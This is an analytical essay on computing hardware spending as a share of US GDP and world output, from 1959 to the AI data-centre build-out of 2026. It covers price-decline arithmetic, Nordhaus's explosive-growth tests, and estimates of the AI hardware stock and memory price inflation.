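The longest consistent record of spending on computers covers private businesses in the United States. They bought $20 million of computers and peripheral equipment in 1959 and $160 billion in 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The table shows these purchases as a share of US GDP, from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*. The last column sums three years of purchases, which is the value of the stock at cost if machines last three years.

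| Year | Purchases (billions) | Share of US GDP | Three years' purchases as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $0.02 | 0.004% | – |
| 1970 | $2.7 | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | $12.5 | 0.44% | 1.1% |
| 1986 | $33.4 | 0.73% | 2.2% |
| 1991 | $37.7 | 0.61% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | $103.2 | 1.01% | 2.8% |
| 2007 | $95.4 | 0.66% | 1.9% |
| 2017 | $105.8 | 0.54% | 1.6% |
| 2022 | $160.3 | 0.62% | 1.7% |

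Computer purchases rose quickly as a share of GDP in the early 1960s, then stayed between 0.20% and 0.27% from 1966 to 1977. The share had nearly tripled to 0.78% by 1984, as personal computers spread. It dipped around 1991 and peaked at 1.01% in 1999 and 2000. The earliest figures are doubtful. Recorded purchases rose almost tenfold between 1959 and 1960, although companies had been buying computers for most of the 1950s, so the jump is probably partly due to how statisticians classified the early machines.

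Business spending on computers fell as a share of GDP after 2000 because it rose only 2.5% by 2017, while GDP nearly doubled. Purchases then rose 52% in five years, bringing them back to 0.62% of GDP. From 1981 to 2022, annual purchases stayed between 0.53% and 1.01% of GDP, a narrow range for a period in which computers became millions of times cheaper per operation.

In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel independently estimated the stock of computer hardware at 2.0% of the yearly output of US non-farm businesses in 1974–1995, 3.0% in 1996–2004 and 2.4% in 2005–2012. Those businesses produce about three quarters of GDP, so the last two figures are roughly 2.3% and 1.8% of GDP. These are close to the value of three years' purchases, which averaged 2.5% and 1.9% of GDP in the same periods.

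### How far the US can stand for the world

World figures are scarcer and cover fewer years. AI Impacts quotes a market research firm's estimate that world computer hardware revenue was $193 billion in 2009, having grown by 5.4% a year since 2005, which implies about $157 billion in 2005. US business purchases grew by only 1.4% a year over the same period, so they fell from 54% of the world total to 46%. World output had been growing by about 6% a year up to 2007, so hardware spending probably changed little as a share of world output in those years, while it drifted down as a share of US output.

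World spending in 2007 was also a smaller share of output than US business spending. It was $175 billion to $320 billion, or 0.27% to 0.48% of GWP, compared with 0.66% of US GDP for US businesses, even though the world figures should include households and governments. For 2012, Gartner's forecast of $420 billion for computers, tablets, storage and networking was nearly 0.6% of GWP. Gartner's broader total for 2015, which includes phones, was 1.1%. Most of the rise between these figures comes from counting more products, so they don't show that the world's spending share doubled.

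The US series therefore matches the world's spending share to within a factor of about two, and it probably reflects the share's rise before 2000. It is a poor guide to the decline afterwards, because other countries were increasing their purchases faster than the US was.

Production records are an even worse guide to how much computing a country buys. Byrne and colleagues report that US production of computer hardware fell by 61% as a share of non-farm business output, from 1.12% in 1996–2004 to 0.44% in 2005–2012. They attribute much of the fall in US production of computers, communication equipment and chips to manufacturing moving abroad. Business purchases of computers fell by only 26% relative to GDP between the same two periods. US semiconductor output fell from 0.80% to 0.52% of non-farm business output, but this is a poor measure of computing purchases, partly because many chips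 go into phones, cars and industrial equipment.

### The arithmetic of a steady share

The hardware share is capacity times price divided by output, so its yearly change follows from the changes in those three quantities. If capacity grows at rate c, the price per operation falls at rate p and output grows at rate y, the share grows at rate s:

**1 + s = (1 + c) × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + y)**

The world's computing capacity grew about 268,000-fold from 1986 to 2007, or 81% a year, according to Hilbert and López's inventory. World output grew 6% a year, so the share would have stayed flat if the price of computing capacity had fallen by about 42% a year, or by a factor of 79,000 over the 21 years.

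Small errors in the yearly rate of price decline have large effects over such a long period. If prices had fallen by 43% a year instead of 42%, the share would have ended up 31% lower. Measured price declines differ by much more than one percentage point. In the series Nordhaus built from 253 devices, prices fell 52% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 46% a year from 1995 to 2006. At those rates, the hardware share would have shrunk to about a fifteenth of its 1986 level by 2007. Nordhaus removes general inflation from his prices. With 2.5% a year added back, the share would still have fallen to about a ninth.

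The blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) quotes a passage from his later work that says the cost of computing fell 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. This is probably a logarithmic rate, like those in his earlier paper. A logarithmic rate of 53% means a yearly fall of 41%, which would have made computing 10^17 times cheaper over the period. A literal yearly fall of 53% would have made it 10^24 times cheaper. With 2.5% inflation added back, a 41% yearly fall would have roughly doubled the hardware share between 1986 and 2007.

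Two price trends from the same economist thus imply that the share either doubled or fell by nearly 90%. US businesses' purchases went from 0.73% of GDP in 1986 to 0.66% in 2007, which rules out changes that large for them. Spending is much better evidence of how the share moved, and the price trend is better treated as a result of the calculation than as an input.

Much of the difficulty is that the 81% covers very different kinds of chips. The capacity of general-purpose computers, which account for most of the recorded spending, grew by 61% a year. For their share to stay flat, the price of that capacity had to fall by 34% a year. That is between the 16% to 27% in official US indexes for whole machines and the 46% to 52% that Nordhaus measured for computation alone. The rate is plausible because buyers were paying for screens, disks and ports as well as processors.

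### The apparent slowdown after 2007

AI Impacts estimated that world computing capacity at the end of 2015 was between 1 and 7.5 times its 2007 level, which it converted to growth of 0% to 25% a year. It found so large a slowdown surprising and suggested that prices might have been falling more slowly, or that people might have cut their spending because extra hardware no longer brought large returns.

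Slower growth in spending explains very little of the slowdown in capacity growth. US business purchases grew by 5.1% a year from 1986 to 2007 and by 0.8% a year from 2007 to 2015. If they had kept their 2007 share of GDP, they would have been 19% higher in 2015. By comparison, nine years of capacity growth at 81% a year instead of 25% would have produced 28 times as much capacity.

Slower price declines could explain far more, depending on which price measurements are right. The table shows how fast capacity would have grown if spending rose by 0.8% a year and prices fell at various measured rates.

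| Price measure | Period | Yearly fall in price | Implied growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US index for microprocessors | 2012 | Almost none | About 1% |
| Byrne and colleagues, computer hardware relative to other goods | 2005–2012 | About 15% | 18% |
| AI Impacts, cheapest 32-bit hardware | 2011–2017 | 13% to 21% | 16% to 28% |
| Federal Reserve index for microprocessors | 2006–2011 | 36% | 57% |
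| AI Impacts, price per MIPS | 2000–2014 | 44% | 79% |

The two microprocessor indexes measure the same products but give very different results. The official index fell by about 50% a year from the late 1990s to 2007, then fell more slowly each year until it barely moved in 2012. Byrne and colleagues suspected that it relied on list prices that no longer reflected what buyers paid. Intel used to cut a chip's list price when a better one appeared, but in many cases it stopped doing so, and it may have given customers discounts that the lists did not show. Byrne and colleagues' own index, which the Federal Reserve adopted, uses only each chip's price at launch, an approach they call a very rough way around the problem.

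They also found a real slowdown in performance growth. For ordinary users, Intel's processors became about 30% faster a year from 2001 to 2012, a slower pace than in the 1990s. Chips had begun to overheat as clock speeds rose, so from 2006 Intel put several cores on each chip instead of relying on faster clocks. Even a rapid fall in chip prices would have lowered computer prices much less, because semiconductors made up only about 22% of the cost of computer hardware.

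The official data on whole computers suggest that the slowdown began before 2007. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) calculated that the ratio of the quality-adjusted US computer stock to business output rose by 21.1% a year in the 1990s and by 6.3% a year from 2000 to 2012. The 6.3% figure is too low if the official price indexes missed some of the decline in prices, but US spending on computers, measured in dollars, had also stopped growing by then.

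The growth estimate of 0% to 25% a year also depends on the doubtful price of $3 per GFLOPS. At $0.30, the same spending would imply growth of 35% to 62% a year. Those rates are too high, because few buyers chose the cheapest chips, but they show that most of the apparent slowdown to 2015 could come from the price AI Impacts used.

AI Impacts' 2023 estimate for GPUs and TPUs does not depend on that price. It implies growth of 21% a year since 2007, or 13% to 26% using the low and high estimates, though the calculation mixes units.

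At least some of the slowdown must have been real. If capacity had kept growing by 81% a year, it would have reached 2.7 × 10^24 operations per second by 2023. Even at the H100's price for 8-bit arithmetic, $0.017 per GFLOPS, that hardware would have cost $46 trillion, many times what the world had spent on computing hardware.

The value of the world's hardware puts a rough ceiling on how fast computing capacity could have grown. Suppose that hardware was worth $2.5 trillion in early 2023, about the cost of three years of purchases in 2015, including phones. If all of it had been H100s, capacity would have grown since 2007 by 22% a year in ordinary 32-bit operations, 39% in 32-bit operations on tensor cores, or 51% in 8-bit operations. All three rates are well below 81%, even though the H100 was much better value than the average machine in use.

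The choice of operation therefore changes the measured growth rate from 22% to 51% for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, or grew 35% a year. It also found that moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores made them about ten times faster again, a gain that a 32-bit count leaves out.

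The unexplained part mainly concerns the 2007 total, which depends heavily on how Hilbert and López converted the speeds of graphics chips into MIPS. If the conversion overstated those speeds tenfold, growth to 2023 would be about 39% a year instead of 21%. Only a new count of 2007's machines in FLOPS, at a stated precision, could show how sharp the slowdown was.

A low average can also hide rapid growth in one kind of hardware. Computing power from Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. These chips were still a small part of the world's capacity in early 2023, so their growth has little effect on the total.

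### A test for explosive growth

Economists have also used the value of computers and other information technology to look for signs that AI will transform the economy. Nordhaus asked whether the US was approaching a "Singularity", which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year.

In his model, producers combine labour, which grows slowly or not at all, with information capital, which keeps getting better and cheaper. Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, firms respond to a fall in the price of information capital by buying so much more of it that its share of total costs rises. Eventually the economy consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity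 is below 1, firms still buy more information capital as it gets cheaper, but its share of total costs falls, and the slow growth of labour limits economic growth.

For two goods, the ratio of their shares changes each year by

**(elasticity − 1) × difference in the rates at which their prices fall**

If the elasticity is 1.25 and computer prices fall 10% a year relative to other prices, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Nordhaus used the same elasticity and rate of improvement in his growth model, with a constant supply of labour, and found that growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

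For the US, this formula gives an elasticity of roughly 1.4 up to 2000 and roughly 0.6 over the following decade. The official computer price index fell by about 17% a year between 1959 and 2000, while business purchases of computers rose by 8.7% a year relative to GDP from 1960. From 2000 to 2010, prices fell by 10% a year and the spending share fell by 4% a year. These estimates are crude because they ignore inflation in other prices and attribute the whole rise in the share before 2000 to cheaper computers, although many firms were buying their first ones. Still, this reversal matters for forecasts, because cheaper computing raised the share of output that US businesses spent on it only until about 2000.

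Nordhaus derived several tests from the model, including whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether wages were rising faster. Another was whether information capital was becoming a larger part of all capital. It was, but only because of software and research. The table shows his figures for each type's share of all US private fixed assets.

| Year | Software | Research and development | Information processing equipment | Computers alone (part of the previous column) |
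|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| 1990 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| 2012 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

Hardware alone would not have met the test after 1990. Income data show the same split between hardware and software. Byrne and colleagues estimated that computer hardware's share of non-farm business income fell from 1.5% in 1996–2004 to 1.1% in 2005–2012, while software's share rose from 2.8% to 3.8%.

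The only other test to pass was for a rising share of national income going to capital of all kinds, and the remaining five failed. Extrapolating the two positive trends, Nordhaus found that growth would not reach 20% a year for about a century or more. He concluded that the Singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion in the version he published in 2021.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible model of a singularity, but that it set a good standard for others. He asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and made strong assumptions about how technology would change. The commenter also doubted that information capital would come to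 dominate while physical capital kept growing slowly, but still thought the tests were evidence against a singularity soon.

More seriously, the trend might not give much warning. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, partly because an AI workforce could expand very quickly. If so, the elasticity could jump once machines can do most jobs, and data from decades when computers could replace workers in only a few tasks would be of little use for predicting what happens next.

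The test is still in use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve US indicators, three of them from Nordhaus. It fits a trend to each indicator's data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates how far the indicator might move by chance from its 2010 level. A reading above 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence.

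In the update of July 1, 2026, information processing equipment's share of business equipment had returned to a level last seen in the early 2000s. The lab rated this as mild evidence of transformation and saw no decisive evidence across the twelve indicators. The rise reverses a long decline, but it is only weak evidence of something unprecedented because the share has been this high before.

The lab's measure also differs from Nordhaus's in dividing by business equipment rather than by all private fixed assets, which include buildings. In his figures, information equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% of all private fixed assets between 1990 and 2012, but it was about 24% of business equipment in both years. Computers made up only about a seventh of information equipment in 2012, so either ratio can change for reasons unrelated to computing hardware.

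The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped another of Nordhaus's tests, a rising ratio of capital to output, because the ratio could move in either direction. Companies might accumulate machines before automation had raised output much, raising the ratio. Later, if each machine could produce far more, output would grow faster than the capital stock and the ratio would fall. The hardware share is a capital-to-output ratio for one type of capital, so it too could rise early in a period of explosive growth and fall later.

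## The share since the AI build-out began in 2023

Since 2023, spending on computing infrastructure has risen much faster than output. Juniewicz estimates that AI accounted for about 0.8% of US GDP in early 2026, roughly the whole rise in computing infrastructure's share from its 2015–2022 level.

### How fast spending has risen

No statistical agency records AI investment separately, so Epoch AI infers it, partly from the rise in computer purchases above their earlier trend. Official statistics also combine data centre networking with other communications equipment, so Epoch AI makes its own estimate for data centre networking.

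The networking estimate starts from Arista, which had 19% of the world market for data centre Ethernet switches in the third quarter of 2025. This implies a market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 70% of that, or $25 billion, to the United States and adds an estimate for a type of switch that Nvidia sells.

Since mid-2023, computer purchases have grown in step with net imports of GPUs and with Nvidia's revenue from US customers, which also supports attributing the growth to AI. The method could still overstate AI's part if businesses bought more ordinary computers than the trend predicts, or understate it if they cut those purchases to pay for AI. The estimate also leaves out governments and everything that American companies build abroad.

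Analysts usually start worldwide estimates with the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections put their 2026 capex above $800 billion, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

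Hyperscaler capex is an imperfect measure of AI investment. It omits other companies' spending, includes projects unrelated to AI, and doesn't show which country the money goes to. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts from a consensus forecast of $794 billion and makes several adjustments:

- It adds other companies exposed to AI, inside and outside the US, and uses media reports for important private ones.
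- It subtracts what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, on the view that nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. It treats most other listed companies the same way, but counts all capex by the private AI companies.
- It removes finance leases where it can, because the company that owns the leased equipment may already have counted it.
- It uses the locations of announced projects to divide the total between countries.

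The adjusted estimate of AI investment in 2026 is about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the US. The unadjusted figure understates world investment by about $200 billion and overstates US investment by about the same amount.

Goldman Sachs checked the total in two ways. It compared the gross profits of listed companies that benefit from the build-out with what analysts had projected in 2022. It also measured the rise in US investment from official data and used trade data to infer investment elsewhere. Both checks gave around $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the US. The profit check also measures change since 2022, so any error from attributing all growth since then to AI would affect it too.

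Goldman Sachs puts the world total at 0.9% of world GDP. A total of $1 trillion would be 0.8% of the IMF's $128 trillion figure for world GDP, so the bank probably used a lower GDP figure or an unrounded total somewhat above $1 trillion.

Its US figure, 1.8% of GDP, is more than twice Epoch AI's 0.8%. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's figure is for the first quarter and spending has climbed since. But even if the US rate had doubled between the first quarter and the last, the average for the year would be only about 1.2%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what the figures count. Company capex can include land, power equipment and advance payments to suppliers, which do not appear in purchases of computers or in construction spending.

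### Overlapping totals

The market research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The nine are the five American companies above and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The American companies account for nearly 90% of the total in an August forecast of $886.7 billion, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

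A year earlier, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast capital spending of more than $520 billion for eight of the companies, all but ByteDance. Adding ByteDance explains little of the increase to $957 billion, since all four Chinese companies together make up only about a tenth of the total.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centre products brought in $107.6 billion of this, an annual rate of $430 billion.

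Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion, TrendForce's $957 billion and Nvidia's $430 billion overlap, so adding them to get $2.4 trillion, or 1.9% of GWP, would count many of the same chips three times. In the third quarter of Nvidia's 2027 fiscal year, $60.1 billion of its data centre revenue came from hyperscalers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and that money is also part of their capex. Smaller cloud companies and other businesses paid the other $47.5 billion, and Goldman Sachs' total includes many of them too.

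The totals are more useful as checks on one another. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro raised its forecast for all data centre capex in 2026 to more than $1 trillion. This forecast includes non-AI data centres, so it should be higher than Goldman Sachs' total. If it is only slightly above $1 trillion, Goldman Sachs has probably counted some non-AI capex as AI.

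### Three estimates of the AI hardware stock

The value of existing AI hardware can be estimated from investment, electric power or chip counts. The comparison starts at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI's chip counts are most reliable for that date, and then moves forward a year. All three estimates include servers but not buildings.

Goldman Sachs estimates that cumulative AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. Subtracting the $1 trillion for 2026 leaves $800 billion by the end of 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that a 200-megawatt data centre campus costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion, or about two thirds, for computing equipment. At that share, cumulative investment in computing equipment is $530 billion at the end of 2025 and $1.2 trillion at the end of 2026. The 2026 total is 0.94% of GWP, or 1.1% if world output is the $111 trillion that Goldman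 Sachs' rounded figures imply.

These figures are historical costs. If spending doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 and hardware loses 30% of its value a year, the $1.2 trillion of equipment will be worth about $980 billion at the end of 2026. Deducting half a year's loss from new purchases lowers this to $830 billion. The reduction is modest because more than half of the spending is in 2026.

Van Nieuwerburgh's campus works out at $41 billion per gigawatt, of which $28 billion is equipment. Applying these figures worldwide also requires an estimate of the power that all AI data centres draw. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then would need about 22 gigawatts.

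Epoch AI's chip data give a somewhat higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that the first 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips alone. Scaling up to 20 million H100-equivalents gives 27 gigawatts for whole data centres, which implies that the equipment was worth $630 billion to $750 billion at the end of 2025.

No count exists yet for the end of 2026. If the computing capacity sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, cumulative sales will reach about 49 million H100-equivalents by then, including 29 million added in 2026. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, 200 megawatts supports about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300, each with 72 chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each H100-equivalent needs 0.95 kilowatts. The 2026 additions would therefore need about 28 gigawatts, bringing the total to 50 to 55 gigawatts,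 with equipment worth $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

Buyers spent $355 billion on AI chips from 2023 to 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, or roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent. A complete server costs about 1.4 times as much as its chips, which puts the total for servers at about $500 billion. This may be slightly too high, because Nvidia's chip revenue already includes some sales of server parts.

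At the average price at the end of 2025, about $11,400 per H100-equivalent, another 29 million in 2026 would cost $330 billion as bare chips and $460 billion in servers, which would bring the stock to $960 billion. The extrapolated server cost is close to the AI server revenue of about $479 billion that TrendForce expects in 2026, according to EconoTimes.

| Basis of the estimate | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2026, share of GWP |
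|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, two thirds of the total | $530 billion | $1.2 trillion | 0.94% |
| Power, at $28 billion of equipment per gigawatt | $630 billion to $750 billion | $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| Chips at purchase price, plus servers | $500 billion | $960 billion | 0.75% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with the thousandfold disagreements over capacity in earlier work. The power and chip estimates both use Epoch AI's count, so an error in that count would shift both in the same direction without affecting the investment estimate.

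The investment estimate is higher than the chip estimate mainly because it covers more equipment. It includes storage, the network between servers, and any advance payments for hardware that has not arrived. It would also include any spending that Goldman Sachs wrongly attributed to AI.

The power estimate is the highest because it values every gigawatt as if it held new GB300 racks. Much of the power that companies installed before 2025 runs H100s, which need more electricity for the same computing capacity and so cost less per gigawatt. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed cost of a gigawatt, which Bernstein analysts put at $36 billion and Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts at $60 billion to $80 billion, according to EMSNow's *AI dreams crash into stark $7 trln reality*.

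Dividing the cumulative investment of $1.8 trillion by 50 to 55 gigawatts gives $33 billion to $36 billion per gigawatt, close to Bernstein's figure. At Huang's lowest figure, 50 gigawatts would have cost $3 trillion, far more than the total invested. His range may still be right for a site started today with the newest hardware, but it is too high for valuing what already exists.

The evidence therefore best supports a stock of roughly $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion at cost, or 0.8% to 0.9% of GWP. This is much higher than the late-2025 estimate of 0.17% to 0.4% based on Nvidia's chip prices, because it covers whole servers and about three times as much computing capacity.

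### Adding ordinary servers, personal computers and phones

AI servers are only part of the world's hardware. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives IDC's sales figures for the second quarter of 2026. Servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion and servers with other accelerator chips $27.5 billion. Ordinary servers brought in the remaining $51.4 billion, or about $206 billion a year at that rate.

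A full-year calculation gives a similar answer. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts total server revenue in 2026 at $685 billion in its text and $702 billion in its table. Subtracting TrendForce's $479 billion for AI servers leaves $206 billion to $223 billion for ordinary servers. Growth rates reported by Stolarski and colleagues imply that ordinary servers were selling at only about $132 billion a year in the second quarter of 2025. If sales in earlier years were similar, three years of purchases cost about $0.5 trillion and five years about $0.7 trillion.

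Phones and personal computers are harder to value. Gartner estimated that the world spent $662 billion on devices, mostly these two products, in 2015. If spending has not changed in dollars since then, three years of purchases cost $2 trillion. If it has kept pace with world output, it has reached $1.14 trillion a year, and three years of purchases cost about $3.2 trillion.

Chip sales suggest that 2026 may be nearer the upper figure. Gartner (2026) expects chip revenue of $1,555 billion in 2026, with AI data centres accounting for 36.5%. The other $987 billion comes from chips for everything else, including cars, industrial machines and ordinary servers. Phones and personal computers account for only part of this, but their prices also cover screens, batteries and cameras.

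The table adds the groups together, using the full range of the AI estimates. It assumes a life of three years for phones and personal computers and three to five years for ordinary servers.

| Hardware | Purchases in 2026 | Stock at cost, end of 2026 | Stock as a share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | $0.48 trillion | $1.0 trillion to $1.5 trillion | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Ordinary servers | $0.21 trillion | $0.5 trillion to $0.7 trillion | 0.4% to 0.5% |
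| Phones and personal computers | $0.66 trillion to $1.14 trillion | $2.0 trillion to $3.2 trillion | 1.6% to 2.5% |
| All | $1.35 trillion to $1.83 trillion | $3.5 trillion to $5.4 trillion | 2.7% to 4.2% |

The hardware share at cost is thus around 3% to 4%. The comparable estimate for 2015, which also includes phones, was 3.4%, so the AI build-out has not clearly raised the total share. Annual spending on hardware, at 1.1% to 1.4% of world output in 2026, is equal to or somewhat above the 2015 figure of 1.1%. The mix of spending has changed, with servers alone now accounting for about 0.55% of world output a year, compared with 0.23% in 2015 for Gartner's wider category of data centre systems.

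The total depends most on spending on phones and personal computers. The stock varies by $1.2 trillion across the range of estimates for that spending, more than twice as much as it does from the disagreement over AI hardware. Service life has the next largest effect. If people keep their phones and computers for four years instead of three, the stock at cost rises by another amount between $0.7 trillion and $1 trillion.

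The share also depends on whether hardware is counted at its original cost or its current value. Suppose ordinary servers, phones and personal computers are worth half of what they cost, roughly the proportion that Sacramento County's tax schedule gives for computers bought over three years. AI hardware is newer, so suppose it is worth three quarters of its cost. All the world's hardware would then be worth $2 trillion to $3.1 trillion, or 1.6% to 2.4% of GWP.

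### More computing or dearer computing

Some of the extra spending in 2026 pays for higher prices rather than more computing. Memory has become far more expensive because AI servers need a lot of it and manufacturers can't expand production quickly. TrendForce found that contract prices for server memory (DRAM) rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and expects a further rise of about 270% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). Together, these increases would make server memory about six times as expensive as in mid-2025. Prices of enterprise solid-state drives would rise about 4.5-fold over the same period.

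Most of the increase came early in the year. Contract prices for DDR5, the main type of server memory, rose 93% to 98% in the first quarter and 53% to 58% in the second, according to TrendForce, which expected further rises of 13% to 18% in the third and 3% to 8% in the fourth. The contract price of HBM4, the newest generation of the fast memory attached to AI chips, was flat from the second quarter onwards. The increase therefore affected ordinary servers more than AI chips.

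In Gartner's figures, memory accounts for 83% of the growth in chip sales from 2025 to 2026. Memory revenue rises from $220 billion to $837 billion, while revenue from all other chips rises by 22%, from $589 billion to $718 billion. If we assume for illustration that the quantity of memory sold grew by a quarter, higher prices added about $560 billion to what buyers paid, or 0.44% of GWP. The effect on computing hardware is smaller, since cars and other products also contain memory and some buyers are stockpiling it.

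Server sales show the same pattern. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 52% higher than a year earlier, according to Stolarski and colleagues, but the number of servers sold rose by only 15.4%, so the average price rose by 32%.

| Type of server | Average price, mid-2025 | Average price, mid-2026 | Change in price | Change in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $9,800 | $13,000 | +33.5% | +16.7% |
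| With GPUs | $118,600 | $170,200 | +43.6% | −10.8% |

The average price also rises when buyers choose more powerful machines, so these changes are only a rough measure of pure price increases. The problem is worst for GPU servers, because a server with the latest chips does far more work than one from a year earlier. The table omits servers with other accelerators, although revenue from them more than tripled. That growth may be one reason TrendForce expects AI server shipments to rise by 32% in 2026 even though IDC counted fewer GPU servers in the second quarter.

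IDC expects about 12% more servers to be sold in all of 2026 than in 2025, when the market was worth $454 billion. At 2025's average price, those servers would cost $508 billion. The spending forecast is about $180 billion to $190 billion higher, so more expensive and more powerful servers together raise spending's share of GWP by about 0.15 percentage points.

Ordinary servers probably gained computing power more slowly than AI servers, so most of their price increase is likely inflation rather than better performance. Buyers are spending $210 billion on ordinary servers in 2026. The same servers would have cost about $157 billion at mid-2025 prices, a difference of $53 billion, or 0.04% of GWP.

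For AI servers, by contrast, the computing capacity sold has grown much faster than spending. Revenue from all servers with accelerator chips rose by about 50% in the year to mid-2026. If capacity sold continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, buyers paid about 40% less per H100-equivalent. More computing therefore explains the growth in AI spending better than higher prices do, although the price per operation would have fallen further if the shortage of memory had not raised its price.

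TrendForce's figures suggest that prices had a much stronger effect on the cloud companies' spending. It estimates that memory will make up 47% of their capex in 2026, which was then on course to rise by 98%. If memory prices had tripled on average, the same purchases at the old prices would have raised capex by only about 36%. But the 47% is hard to reconcile with the other equipment these companies need. If equipment makes up two thirds of capex, memory would be about 70% of that equipment, leaving little for processors and networking. The figure may include advance payments for later deliveries, and some of the memory reaches the companies inside Nvidia's products.

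At historical cost, higher prices raise only the value of new purchases, but at replacement cost they also raise the value of machines that people already own. An ordinary server that cost $9,800 in 2025, for example, would cost about $13,000 to replace with a typical new one. Applying that increase to all the ordinary servers bought before 2026 adds about $90 billion to $180 billion, or roughly 0.1% of GWP, without any change in computing capacity.

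The power estimate may not yet reflect these increases. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put the equipment in a 200-megawatt campus at $5.6 billion. The September version kept that figure, although TrendForce's contract prices for DDR5 rose by about 80% over the second and third quarters.

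## How much computing the world could afford

The formula for valuing hardware also works in reverse, turning a share of world output into an amount of computing:

**Affordable capacity = share of output × GWP ÷ full cost per unit**

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the full cost of an AI data centre, including buildings, cooling and power connections, at $41 billion per gigawatt. In his example, a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB300 racks provides about 1.05 million H100-equivalents, or $39,000 each. The table applies these figures to the 2026 GWP of $128 trillion. Its last column compares one year's purchases with the total of 49 million H100-equivalents that companies will have bought by the end of 2026 if recent growth continues.

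| Share of GWP | Yearly budget | Gigawatts a year | H100-equivalents a year | Multiple of all AI chips bought by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.28 trillion | 31 | 33 million | 0.7 |
| 5% | $6.4 trillion | 156 | 164 million | 3.4 |
| 10% | $12.8 trillion | 312 | 329 million | 6.7 |

Spending 5% of GWP every year for five years would add about 780 gigawatts. AI data centres will need only 50 to 55 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

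The amount of computing that 1% of GWP could buy depends heavily on the cost per gigawatt. It would buy 36 gigawatts at the Bernstein analysts' figure of $36 billion, but only 16 to 21 at Jensen Huang's $60 billion to $80 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost, it would buy 27 if world output is $111 trillion, as Goldman Sachs' rounded figures imply. Calculating from actual spending gives a number of chips similar to the table's. If $1 trillion of AI investment in 2026 buys 29 million H100-equivalents, 1% of GWP would buy 37 million.

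Better chips increase the number of H100-equivalents a budget buys, but not the power those chips draw. Epoch AI reports that a dollar's worth of AI chips has drawn roughly the same power over time, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. If that continues, a budget of 1% of GWP will keep requiring roughly 30 new gigawatts a year.

### How much room is left

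AI investment can grow much faster than the economy for years only while it is a small share of output. If the share doubled every year from Goldman Sachs' figure of 0.9% for 2026, it would be 1.8% in 2027, 3.6% in 2028, 7.2% in 2029 and 14.4% in 2030, passing 10% after about three and a half years. If instead spending in dollars doubled every year while world output grew 5% a year, the share would take about three months longer to reach 10%.

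Investment in computing already has less room to grow than it did. In March 2025, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) described investment of 10% of world GDP as roughly a 50-fold increase over the level at the time. Reaching 10% from Goldman Sachs' figure of 0.9% would take an 11-fold increase. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but that is unlikely to explain most of the change.

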